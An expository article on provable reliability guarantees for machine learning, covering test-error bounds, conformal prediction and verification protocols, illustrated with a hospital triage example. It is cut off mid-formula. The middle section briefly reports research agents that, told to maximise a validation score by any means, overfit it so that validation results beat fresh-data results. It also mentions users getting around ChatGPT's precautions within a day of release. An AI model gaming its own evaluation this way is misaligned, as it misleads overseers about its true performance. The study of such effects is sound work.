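# Provable guarantees for the reliability and accountability of machine learning systems

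## What a guarantee says and what it assumes

In machine learning, a provable guarantee is a theorem that a learned system has a certain property, either always or with a stated probability, if certain assumptions hold. Engineers fit such systems to data instead of writing out their rules, so nobody can establish how one will behave on new cases by reading its code. Testing gives some indication, and a guarantee adds an argument for why that indication should carry over to untested cases, along with the conditions the argument depends on. The oldest guarantees concern programs that sort cases into classes. Researchers have since tried to extend them to programs that write text and, most recently, to programs that act.

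### A predictor, a generator and an agent

A hospital might use three learned systems. The first is a triage classifier, which computes an urgency score from the record a nurse fills in at the front desk (age, pulse, temperature, complaint) and labels the patient urgent if the score reaches a threshold. It is a predictor, a system that outputs a label or a number. The second system drafts letters to patients and their family doctors. It is a generator, a system that outputs text or other content. The third is an agent, which orders blood tests, reads the results, orders more tests if the results call for them, and books appointments. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) uses "agentic" for systems that pursue goals over time, deciding on the next step, using tools and keeping a memory. An agent's trajectory is its full sequence of actions, with the observations that follow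 them.

The three systems make different kinds of errors. The classifier can err only by missing an urgent patient or flagging one who could wait, and a doctor can later determine which patients it got wrong. In a letter of forty statements, one may give the wrong dose, and two doctors may disagree over whether another is misleading. If the agent misreads a blood result at the start, the patient may go through a week of tests that would each have made sense if the reading had been correct.

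### The five parts of a guarantee

Suppose a hospital claims that its triage classifier misses at most 5% of urgent patients. Turning this claim into a guarantee requires specifying five things.

| Part | For the triage classifier |
|---|---|
| System | The classifier, with its internal parameters and its threshold frozen on a given date |
| Specification (the precise statement of the property) | A patient whom two senior doctors later judge urgent gets the label "urgent" |
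| Range of cases | The next urgent patient to reach the front desk, on average over who that might be |
| Allowed probability of failure | 5% |
| Assumptions | Past and new urgent patients could have come in any order; the past records played no part in training |

The proof is short enough to give. The hospital takes 199 past patients whom the doctors judged urgent and whose records nobody used to train the classifier. These are its calibration set, the held-out labelled cases from which it sets the threshold. It computes the score of each patient, sorts the scores, and puts the threshold at the tenth lowest. Now the next urgent patient comes in. If the 200 patients could equally well have arrived in any order, her score is equally likely to hold any of the 200 ranks, and the classifier misses her only if it holds one of the ten lowest. Ten in 200 is 5%. (Ties between scores can only lower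 the figure.)

This argument doesn't depend on the classifier being accurate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook on guarantees built from ranks, that their guarantees hold even for a model that fits the data extremely badly. With a bad classifier, the threshold is so low that nearly everyone gets the urgent label. With fewer than 19 past cases, the only threshold sure to meet the 5% limit is one that flags everybody, so the guarantee is true but useless to the nurse.

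### Past cases and new ones

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the cases, past and new, stays the same however they are reordered. A more familiar assumption is independent sampling, under which every case comes from the same fixed distribution and no case carries information about another. Independent sampling implies exchangeability, but cases can be exchangeable without being independent. For example, if the hospital draws 200 records at random from a cabinet of 1,000 without putting any back, the draws depend on each other because no record can come up twice, but they are exchangeable because every order is equally likely.

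Exchangeability is easy to break without noticing. Suppose the hospital has two candidate classifiers, keeps the one that makes fewer errors on the calibration set, and then sets the threshold on that same set. The 5% guarantee no longer follows, which Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers to show in a similar exercise. The hospital chose the classifier using data from the old patients but not the new one, so the 200 patients can no longer be treated as exchangeable.

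Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to establish the guarantee and the cases the system meets in use. A flu epidemic can cause it, and so can using the system at a second site with older patients. The system can also cause it itself, since nurses who learn which phrases raise the score may start to write their records differently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. That record may no longer predict the car's safety once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. After a shift, the theorem is still true but no longer applies, and the hospital's paperwork still lists the 5% figure without showing that anything has changed.

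How serious this is depends on where the data come from. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) concede that fresh, independent samples are very difficult to guarantee in real conditions. They still assume such samples in part of their theory, as an abstraction that is close enough to reality when an auditor can collect data directly at the source.

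### Which cases the claim covers

The 5% guarantee is marginal, meaning that it bounds the average miss rate over all urgent patients. Suppose one urgent patient in ten is a child, and the classifier misses 32% of the children and 2% of the adults. The overall miss rate is still 5%. A conditional guarantee would bound the miss rate within a stated group, such as children. The hospital can get one by setting a separate threshold for children based on past urgent cases among them, if it has enough of those cases.

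The average is also over possible calibration sets, but a hospital calibrates only once, and its 199 patients may be unrepresentative by chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive how the long-run error rate varies between calibration sets when the samples are independent. By their formula, about one in ten hospitals following the recipe above would have a true miss rate over 7%. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

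A patient may want a guarantee for her own case. *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026), a lecture course at MIT, contrasts a model's 99% accuracy on benchmarks with the question of whether its diagnosis for "MY medical file" is correct. An average does not answer that question, and statistics alone may be unable to. Prediction sets offer several candidate answers and contain the right one with a stated probability. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) restates a theorem that this probability cannot hold at every input unless the sets become degenerate, in effect too large to be informative.

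A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a stated set, rather than on average. For the triage classifier, it might be that the label for a particular patient's record stays the same if the temperature changes by up to 0.3 degrees and the pulse by up to three beats per minute. This guarantee doesn't depend on the distribution of patients, so it still holds if an epidemic changes that distribution. However, it doesn't show that the label is correct, and it doesn't cover inputs outside the set, such as a record where a typing error has moved a decimal point.

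Someone who wants to deceive the hospital isn't limited to small changes either. For example, a vendor that runs the classifier on its own servers could save money by swapping in a cheaper model. The range of cases then becomes every strategy open to a dishonest vendor. Cryptographers define security over such ranges, but they usually limit the adversary's computing time. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan advise preparing for the worst-case adversary within such limits. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) states one of its security conditions for "any efficient adversary", meaning any whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

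Limiting an adversary's computing time helps only if some problems are hard. A one-way function is quick to compute, but no efficient algorithm can reverse it with more than a negligible chance of success. A standard candidate is to cube a number and keep the remainder after dividing by the product of two large secret primes. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so guarantees that need them rest on a conjecture, though one that anybody can try to refute. Some guarantees don't need this conjecture. Differential privacy, for example, limits what an adversary can infer about whether a particular person is in a dataset, regardless of the adversary's computing power.

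### Tests, statistical guarantees and proofs

Szyller (2026), in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, places evidence about learned systems on a spectrum from empirical ("we tested it") through statistical (the property holds with some probability) to formal (it provably holds). Suppose the hospital runs its classifier on last winter's 400 urgent patients and the classifier misses 12. That result is empirical, and strictly it applies only to those 400 people. The statistical guarantee above starts from the same sort of data and adds a proof and an assumption about how the data relate to the next patient. A formal proof treats the classifier as a mathematical function and establishes the property for every input in a set, without using a sample of patients. The claim about temperature and pulse would need a formal proof.

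Failed attempts to break a system are also empirical evidence, but rather weak evidence. In red-teaming, testers search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Any faults they find are valuable to know about, but the search doesn't measure how many they missed. Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which went through months of detailed evaluation before release, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release. Szyller objects that audits by attack assume the auditor is the best attacker there is.

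Ranking guarantees by how formal they are seems right when they cover the same property, as does Szyller's stated aim of moving machine learning towards the formal end of the spectrum. Often, though, they cover different properties. For example, the crude count of 12 in 400 is evidence about whether the classifier recognises a heart attack, while a formal proof about thermometer error has no bearing on that question.

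### Reliability, accountability and the outside checker

The missed patient is a problem of reliability, while the vendor who swaps models is a problem of accountability. Reliability is how often and how badly a system errs. Accountability, in the sense that theorems can address, is what an outsider can check about a model, its training and its outputs. The word usually has a broader meaning, which in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) includes the means of reconstructing actions and failures and assigning them to responsible people or components. A theorem can at best supply evidence for that. A system can have either quality without the other. A vendor may sell an excellent classifier and let nobody examine it, or open all the records of one that is wrong a third of the time.

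Theorems about accountability usually involve a prover, which makes a claim and supplies evidence, and a verifier, which checks the evidence with fewer resources. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, note that the definition would be trivial otherwise, since a verifier with the prover's resources could do the computation itself. A good check is complete and sound. Completeness means that true claims pass if the prover follows the procedure. Soundness means that false claims fail, except with some small probability, whatever the prover does. Amit and colleagues require soundness even against provers with unlimited computing power.

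A spot check can reduce the verifier's work. Suppose a hospital picks 2,000 cases at random, and the vendor claims that its classifier was right on 96% of them. A doctor has to determine each correct label, so the hospital wants to avoid checking every case. It has the vendor submit the full list of results, then rechecks 60 entries chosen at random. If the classifier was right on only 91% of the cases, at least 100 entries on the list are false, and the chance that the 60 rechecks find none of them is under 5%. The hospital must choose the entries after receiving the list, because a vendor that knew the 60 in advance could report those correctly and falsify others.

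An honest vendor always passes this check if its doctors and the hospital's agree on every label, but they will disagree on some. Couteau and colleagues, who use this kind of spot check as their baseline, therefore also design protocols for parties who score some cases differently. Their method works as long as the average disagreement is less than half the error the check has to detect.

The hospital must also trust that its random choice really was random, that its own doctors are right, and that the checking software has no bugs. These make up the trusted base, the components and facts that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not check.

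### Three questions for any guarantee

The assumptions may hold well enough in use for a triage classifier with a steady stream of similar patients. The agent is a harder case, because the appointments it books today help determine which patients and results it handles tomorrow. Dalrymple and colleagues think that one should assume distribution shift will occur with powerful AI, because its use is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

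Proving a property also requires someone to write it down. "Misses an urgent patient" is easy to define if one accepts the doctors' verdict, but the letter-writing model needs something like "does not mislead the patient", which is far harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof that a system meets its specification is verification, and it cannot show that the specification captures what people wanted. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a rule against an AI system ever harming a human would require formal definitions of harm and causation. Theoretical proposals exist for both, but neither is easy to formalise in general.

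Finally, guarantees on the parts of a system do not always combine into a guarantee on the whole. If two safety checks each fail on one case in 100, and fail independently, both fail on one case in 10,000. If they learned from the same records and fail on the same unusual patients, both can fail on as many as one case in 100. The hospital could therefore have sound guarantees for its classifier, its letters and every tool the agent uses, but no guarantee for the combined process that a patient goes through.

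## Error bounds from test samples, from 1971

The simplest guarantee for a single system comes from testing it on new cases. Suppose the hospital's triage classifier labels 10,000 new patients and doctors find that 4% of the labels are wrong. Its true error, the chance of a wrong label on the next patient from the same population, may be higher, since those 10,000 may have been unusually easy. Statisticians could already bound the difference between the test error and the true error for a single fixed classifier. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis bounded it for a whole family of classifiers at once, so that theorems could cover a classifier chosen because it fitted the data.

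### Testing one fixed classifier

Hoeffding's inequality (1963) concerns n independent numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that their average falls short of its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Count each wrong label as 1 and each right one as 0. The average is then the measured error, and its expected value is the true error. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to the allowed probability of failure, δ, and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

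true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 patients and δ = 5%, the square root is 0.012, so the hospital can state with 95% confidence that the true error is at most about 5.2%. The formula does not depend on how the classifier works or how many people live in the area. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients.

The classifier must be fixed before anyone draws the test cases, and the cases must be independent draws from the population of interest. Evaluators often recompute the interval as results come in and stop once it is narrow enough. Each recomputation adds another chance of error, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, constructs intervals that are simultaneously valid at every stopping point, and it still needed 54–62% fewer evaluated samples than the baselines to reach a given precision.

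### Choosing among many classifiers

If the hospital tries a million candidates on the same 10,000 patients and keeps the best, the one it keeps may just have been lucky. The usual remedy is the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each candidate is allowed a millionth of the 5% chance of failure, the margin holds for all of them together, including the one the hospital keeps. The margin grows only from 1.2 to 2.9 points, because it depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. Theorists call it uniform convergence when measured errors approach true errors across the whole class at once.

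Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended the argument to infinite classes. A rule that flags every patient whose pulse exceeds a threshold has infinitely many possible thresholds, but on m patients with different pulses these produce only m + 1 different labellings. They therefore counted labellings instead of rules. The probability that any rule's measured error on m cases differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 4S·e^(−ε²m/8), where S is the largest number of labellings the class can produce on 2m cases. This bound is useful if S grows slowly with m, which it does whenever there is a limit to how many cases the class can label in every possible way. That limit, called the VC dimension, is 1 for the pulse rule and d + 1 for rules that compare a weighted sum of d measurements with a threshold.

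Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, added a demand on the algorithm. An algorithm PAC-learns a class if, for every distribution of cases, every target rule in the class and every choice of ε and δ, a large enough sample lets it return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with error at most ε. Valiant also wanted the computation to be feasible, with a running time that grows only polynomially. For a finite class of |H| rules, an algorithm that returns any rule consistent with the whole sample needs at most this many cases:

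m = ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

In the proof, a given rule with error above ε has probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and so at most e^(−εm), of agreeing with all m cases. Summing over the class bounds the probability that any such rule does so by |H|·e^(−εm), and the formula makes that bound equal to δ.

Suppose a triage rule is a checklist of 20 yes/no findings, each of which must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter. There are about 3.5 billion such rules, yet if one of them is perfect, 500 patients are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. If none is perfect, ensuring that every checklist's measured error is within 5 percentage points of its true error takes ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²) patients, or about 5,100.

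A PAC bound holds for whichever rule the training procedure returns, so the hospital can train on all its patients. A test bound covers only one rule, fixed before the test. It has no ln|H| term, so the margin is smaller, but the hospital has to keep some patients out of training and can't use their results to choose the rule.

Researchers routinely break that last condition by reusing test sets. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using research agents built on the language model Claude. The agents repeatedly trained a model and checked its performance on validation data. In one experiment, the agent learned only whether each attempt beat the best so far. With 50 attempts, there are about 14 million possible feedback histories up to a seventh improvement, so the union bound applies to a class of known size. With 5,000 validation cases,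 the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper inequality gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on five classification tasks, where the actual gaps between validation and fresh-data results were at most 1.9 points. On all eight tasks, agents with this limited feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation cases and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result beat the result on fresh data by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

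### Why the bounds became vacuous for neural networks

A network with 100 million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, is one of 2^1,600,000,000 possible networks. With a million training cases, the union bound gives a margin of about 2,350 percentage points on an error rate that cannot exceed 100%. Counting labellings instead doesn't fix this, because a network's VC dimension also grows with its number of parameters. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) likewise says that the standard bounds often predict error rates above 100%.

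Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that ordinary image networks can fit randomly assigned labels. The class of such networks therefore includes some that make no errors on the training data but do no better than guessing on new cases. No tight bound can hold for every network in the class, even with better algebra. A useful bound has to distinguish the network that training found from the others it could have found.

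PAC-Bayes bounds, which *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) traces to McAllester (1999), do this with a prior. In the simplest version, the analyst gives each network h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights summing to at most 1, and allows it the share δ·P(h) of the failure probability. The union bound then gives, for all networks at once:

true error ≤ training error + √( ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / 2m )

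The general version covers a randomised predictor, which draws its parameters from a distribution. The penalty depends on how far training has moved that distribution from the prior. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used this version to get a non-vacuous bound for a small randomised network that classifies handwritten digits, as described in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025).

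Compression provides a convenient prior, which gives each network a weight of about 2^(−C), where C is the length in bits of its compressed file. If the network with 100 million parameters compresses to 10,000 bits, the margin falls from 2,350 points to about 6. But the guarantee is for the compressed network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* argues that such bounds may not hold for the original, which is usually the one people want to use.

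### What the bounds cover in language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in bits or nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Tokens in a document are not independent, so early bounds treated each document as a single case. This left so few cases that the bounds were non-vacuous only for models compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

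In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted each token as a data point. They could do this because they used an inequality for sequences in which each term may depend on the earlier ones. For Meta's LLaMA2-7B, compressed to 2 bits per parameter, they bounded the loss at 4.28 bits, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. They also showed that the model's first choice of token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time. The bound for the 70-billion-parameter version was worse, at 58.3%, because its file is much larger.

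Lotfi and colleagues bound the expected loss when only the next token is redrawn from the true distribution, averaged over every context in the sampled text. The theorem does not cover new contexts, which are what a user supplies. They answer that the next token is often hard to predict even in a familiar context, and that an approximation of their quantity correlates closely with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models. This is a good reason to take an interest in the quantity, but it is empirical evidence and not part of the guarantee.

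Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. In their worked example, a model with a training loss of about 2 nats has a proven gap of at most 1.8 nats. The bound would become vacuous if the training loss and the gap added up to 11 nats.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) then gave a much shorter description of a trained model. A student model generates candidate training texts from a known random seed, a teacher trained on real data picks one, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the seed and the list of picks can rebuild the student, and the picks take few bits wherever student and teacher already agree. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the description takes roughly one bit per parameter. With a vocabulary of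 50,000 tokens, the formula then gives a gap of about 0.7 nats. The new bound also improves as models grow, whereas the bound for LLaMA2 got worse with size. The new bound holds only for the student, not the teacher.

All of this concerns next-token loss, and Finzi and colleagues concede that the quality of what a model writes may matter more. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the share of tasks that a model gets right. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, where a program can check each answer. Only the change to the base model counts towards the description length, so they distilled that change into very few adjustable numbers and rounded each to one of five levels. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11%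 of the measured accuracy and 9–51% above that of the base model. The proof also covers several rounds of interaction if the environment responds deterministically, or if its randomness can be separated from the model's choices, but it doesn't cover live tools that change over time.

The prior must not depend on the training questions, so the result holds only if the base model had not already seen them, which is difficult to establish for public question collections. Testing on 4,096 fresh questions, as many as Zhu and colleagues sampled to estimate training accuracy, would also give a tighter bound, with a margin of 1.9 points. They note that for labelled data from a new domain that played no part in choosing the model, the compression penalty disappears and only a Hoeffding term remains. Fresh test cases are therefore the better basis for a bound when they are available, and the training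 bounds are more valuable as an explanation of why large models generalise at all.

### Failures too rare to test for

For very rare failures, a direct calculation gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which drops below 5% once np exceeds 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, so showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. An emergency department with 100,000 patients a year would need 30 years to complete three million trials, and neither the classifier nor the mix of patients could change during that time.

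Aviation requires far greater reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure in airliners at about one in a billion flight hours. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running. Even a billion hours without failure would justify only modest confidence. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for n hours without failure has an n/(n + m) chance of surviving another m hours, which is 50% when m equals n.

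Two papers from 1993 made this case against ultra-high reliability claims for software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered other evidence an engineer might add, such as the trend in failures as faults get fixed and good development practice, and concluded that even combined it could not justify such claims. Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined whether several separately written programs could outvote each other's mistakes. The reliability calculation for this approach works only if the programs fail independently, and confirming this at such low failure rates would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

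Yet airliners do get certified, and their record is good. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by prior evidence. Suppose engineers have examined the design and are 95% confident that the software has no faults. After n hours without failure, they can use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable failure rate for the remaining 5%, to expect another 10n failure-free hours. The manufacturer can start with a claim for the first year only, say 100,000 hours across a small fleet, based on 10,000 hours of testing, and extend it as failure-free operating hours build up.

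With the least favourable failure rate, the chance of surviving those 10n hours is about 96%, hardly more than the 95% the engineers started with, so the result depends heavily on their prior confidence. That confidence comes from understanding the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning because training on examples produces inner workings that nobody can follow in detail. They prefer to place little trust in the learned component and surround it with simpler ones that engineers can verify.

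## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage, from 1999

An error bound gives one figure for a whole model, so the same 5% applies to a patient with textbook appendicitis and a patient with puzzling symptoms. Conformal prediction attaches a statement of uncertainty to each prediction. If a model predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for four days, a conformal method turns this into a range, called a prediction set, of say two to six days. It guarantees that ranges made this way contain the true answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 paper by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vapnik and a 1999 paper by Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002.

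### How split conformal prediction works

The hospital needs a trained model, a calibration set that played no part in training, and a score s(x, y) that measures how badly a candidate answer y fits a patient's record x. For length of stay, the score can be the gap between y and the model's prediction. With n calibration patients and an allowed error probability α, the procedure is:

1. Compute the score of each calibration patient, using her true length of stay.
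2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new patient, keep every answer y whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration patients and α = 10%, the rank is 90. If the 90th smallest gap is two days, a new patient with a predicted stay of four days gets a range of two to six days.

The proof uses the same rank argument as the triage classifier. The new patient's range contains her true length of stay exactly when the score of that true value is among the lowest 90 of the 100 scores, so coverage is 90% under exchangeability. In general, if there are no ties, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or between 90% and 91% here. With 99 patients it is exactly 90% because the rank needed no rounding.

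Any score gives this coverage, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in practice, because a poor one produces very large sets. Using the plain gap as the score gives every patient a range of the same width. Dividing the gap by an estimate of how much similar patients' stays vary gives narrower ranges to patients whose stays are more predictable and wider ranges to the rest. With another score, the range starts as a model's estimates of two percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th, and both ends then move outwards or inwards by the same amount. For diagnoses, the score can be the negative of the model's probability, and the set then lists every diagnosis whose probability exceeds a cut-off.

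Researchers often compare methods by their coverage and the average width of their ranges. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a trick that makes this comparison misleading. A method returns an empty set for a random 5% of patients and a range with 94.7% coverage for everyone else. Overall coverage is still 90%, and the average width may even fall, but one patient in 20 receives an answer that is certain to be wrong.

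True coverage also varies between calibration sets, as the triage classifier's miss rate did. By the formula in Angelopoulos and colleagues, about 46% of hospitals that calibrate on 99 independent patients would have a true coverage below 90%, and 6% would be below 85%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) considers the usual guarantee irrelevant when the spread is this large, and proposes one that holds with a stated confidence for the user's own calibration set. A hospital can get this guarantee by choosing a higher rank. For example, if it uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, it can be 97% confident that its coverage is at least 90%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) also favours guarantees of this kind, but warns that they too can lack practical meaning.

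### What the average can hide

Errors can be spread even more unevenly than between children and adults in the triage example. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose blood-pressure predictions are right 95% of the time overall but never for patients under 25. Coverage of 90% would still hold if the ranges were always wrong for a tenth of patients and always right for the rest.

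The guarantee on average coverage still limits how many patients can have very low coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that at most a share δ of cases can have coverage below 1 − α/δ. At α = 10%, for example, at most a fifth of patients can have coverage below 50%, because a larger group would by itself push the overall error rate above 10%.

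The bound improves if coverage varies little between patients. At 95% overall coverage, it guarantees at least 50% coverage for nine in ten patients, or at least 65% if the variance of coverage across patients is 0.01. Colombo estimated variances of 0.007 to 0.015 on four public datasets by checking how often the sets were right for each case's nearest neighbours. The improved figure is guaranteed only with a bound on the error of that estimate, which is difficult to obtain without assuming that neighbours really are alike. Even then, the bound does not show which patients have poor coverage.

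### Why no method can cover every patient separately

Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every exact record for every data distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof for records so detailed that each exact record has zero probability of occurring.

An absurd answer, such as a stay of 900 days, must appear in the prediction set for any record x at least 90% of the time. To see why, consider a second population that is identical to the first, except that a tiny share ε of its patients have record x and stay for 900 days. In the second population, everyone with record x stays for 900 days, so a method that covers every record must include 900 days in the set for x at least 90% of the time. However, a sample of n patients contains one of the added patients with a probability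 of at most nε, so if ε is small enough, the method behaves almost identically on both populations. It must then include 900 days almost as often in the first population, and because ε can be arbitrarily small, the 90% bound holds there too. The same argument applies to every other answer.

Such a method is no more informative than one that ignores the data and returns every possible answer nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time. The proof shows that a method cannot give narrow sets for well-behaved populations and wide ones only for strange populations, because any well-behaved population has a strange one that looks just like it in a finite sample. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for estimating the mean or median outcome at a given record.

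Barber and colleagues asked whether it would be easier to cover every sufficiently large group. Suppose the requirement is 95% coverage in any group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell within one such group, its error rate would be at most 5%. They proved that no method can produce substantially narrower ranges on average. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, the ranges must be about 43% wider than ordinary 95% ranges. The requirement is hard to meet because it includes groups that happen to contain only patients with unusual outcomes, and a finite sample cannot rule such groups out.

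Stronger guarantees are possible with assumptions about the data. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) proves a coverage bound at a single chosen record if the distribution of outcomes meets certain regularity conditions near it. In a hospital, this roughly means that patients with slightly different records have similar prospects. That is often plausible, but it could be false near a treatment threshold, where a small difference in one laboratory value changes a patient's treatment.

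*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes two practical approaches. One adapts the score to each kind of case, and the other gives nearby calibration cases more weight. Both aim to keep the marginal guarantee and to reach conditional coverage approximately, or in the limit of unlimited data. How close a method gets on real data has to be measured, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides metrics and an open-source package for this.

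### Coverage by group and multicalibration

The hospital can guarantee coverage for groups that it fixes in advance. If the groups don't overlap, a separate threshold for each is enough, as it was for children in triage. For a 90% guarantee, each group needs at least nine calibration patients, or its prediction sets will contain every possible answer.

Groups can also be defined by the correct diagnosis. A system that never lists a certain rare disease may still have 90% coverage overall. To prevent this, the hospital can compare each candidate diagnosis only with past patients who turned out to have that diagnosis. The sets then include the disease for at least 90% of the patients who have it.

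Many groups of interest overlap, as when a patient is a woman, over 70 and diabetic. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every sufficiently large group in a chosen collection and give each patient the largest threshold among the groups she belongs to. Whether the ranges stay reasonably narrow depends on the collection's VC dimension, the measure Vapnik and Chervonenkis used for classes of classifiers. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of calibration patients in the smallest group, the ranges are close to the best this approach could give with unlimited data. If the groups can split nearly every set of patients about twice the size of the sample in every possible way, no method can do much better than the crude solution of raising the overall coverage.

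Multicalibration is a similar requirement for predicted probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if, among all the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% go on to have the outcome. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum required this to hold within every group of a large collection, where groups may overlap. In its simplest form, a predictor f is multicalibrated with tolerance τ if, for every group g in the collection and every predicted value v,

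| E[ y − v, given that f(x) = v and x is in g ] | ≤ τ

where y is 1 if the patient has the outcome and 0 otherwise. (The original definition allows exceptions for a small share of each group, since very few of its members may receive a particular value.)

Their algorithm searches for a group and a value where the predictions are off by more than τ, moves those predictions towards the observed frequency, and repeats. Each move reduces the predictor's squared error by at least a fixed amount, so it must eventually stop. The search is the slow part. They showed that it is as hard as finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance when no rule in the class is perfect, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for rich classes.

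Prediction sets have a counterpart to this. Colombo describes a condition from recent work which requires that

E[ h(x) · (C − (1 − α)) ] = 0

where C is 1 if the set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise, and h is a function that gives each record a weight. If h is 1 for diabetics and 0 for everyone else, the condition means that diabetics have exactly the target coverage. Requiring it for every possible h would amount to covering each patient separately, so a feasible method has to restrict h to a limited class. The weights can also describe how much more common each kind of patient is at another hospital, and the condition then gives the target coverage there.

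### Repairs for distribution shift

Exchangeability can fail when the patients change, or when a model calibrated without other models' answers is later given them as input. Researchers have developed repairs that differ in how much the user must know about the change.

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Aaditya Ramdas showed how to keep the coverage guarantee when the mix of cases changes in a known way. Suppose 20% of patients at the first site are over 70, compared with 40% at the second. The likelihood ratio is a group's share of patients at the second site divided by its share at the first, so it is 2 for the over-70s and 0.75 for everyone else. The hospital weights each calibration score by its patient's ratio. It then adds the new patient's weight at the top of the list, as if her score were infinite, and sets the threshold where the accumulated weight, from the lowest score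 up, reaches 90% of the total. Coverage at the second site is then at least 90%.

This depends on the ratio being correct, and on patients with the same record having the same prospects at both sites. Reweighting by age will not correct for earlier discharges at the second site, or for a kind of patient the first site never treated. In practice the hospital would usually have to estimate the ratio, and the theorem doesn't account for errors in that estimate.

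The same four researchers published a bound in 2023 for changes that nobody can describe in advance. The user fixes the weights beforehand, for instance by letting each patient count 1% less than the next one to arrive. If the patients are independent, coverage is at least

1 − α − 2 · Σ wᵢdᵢ

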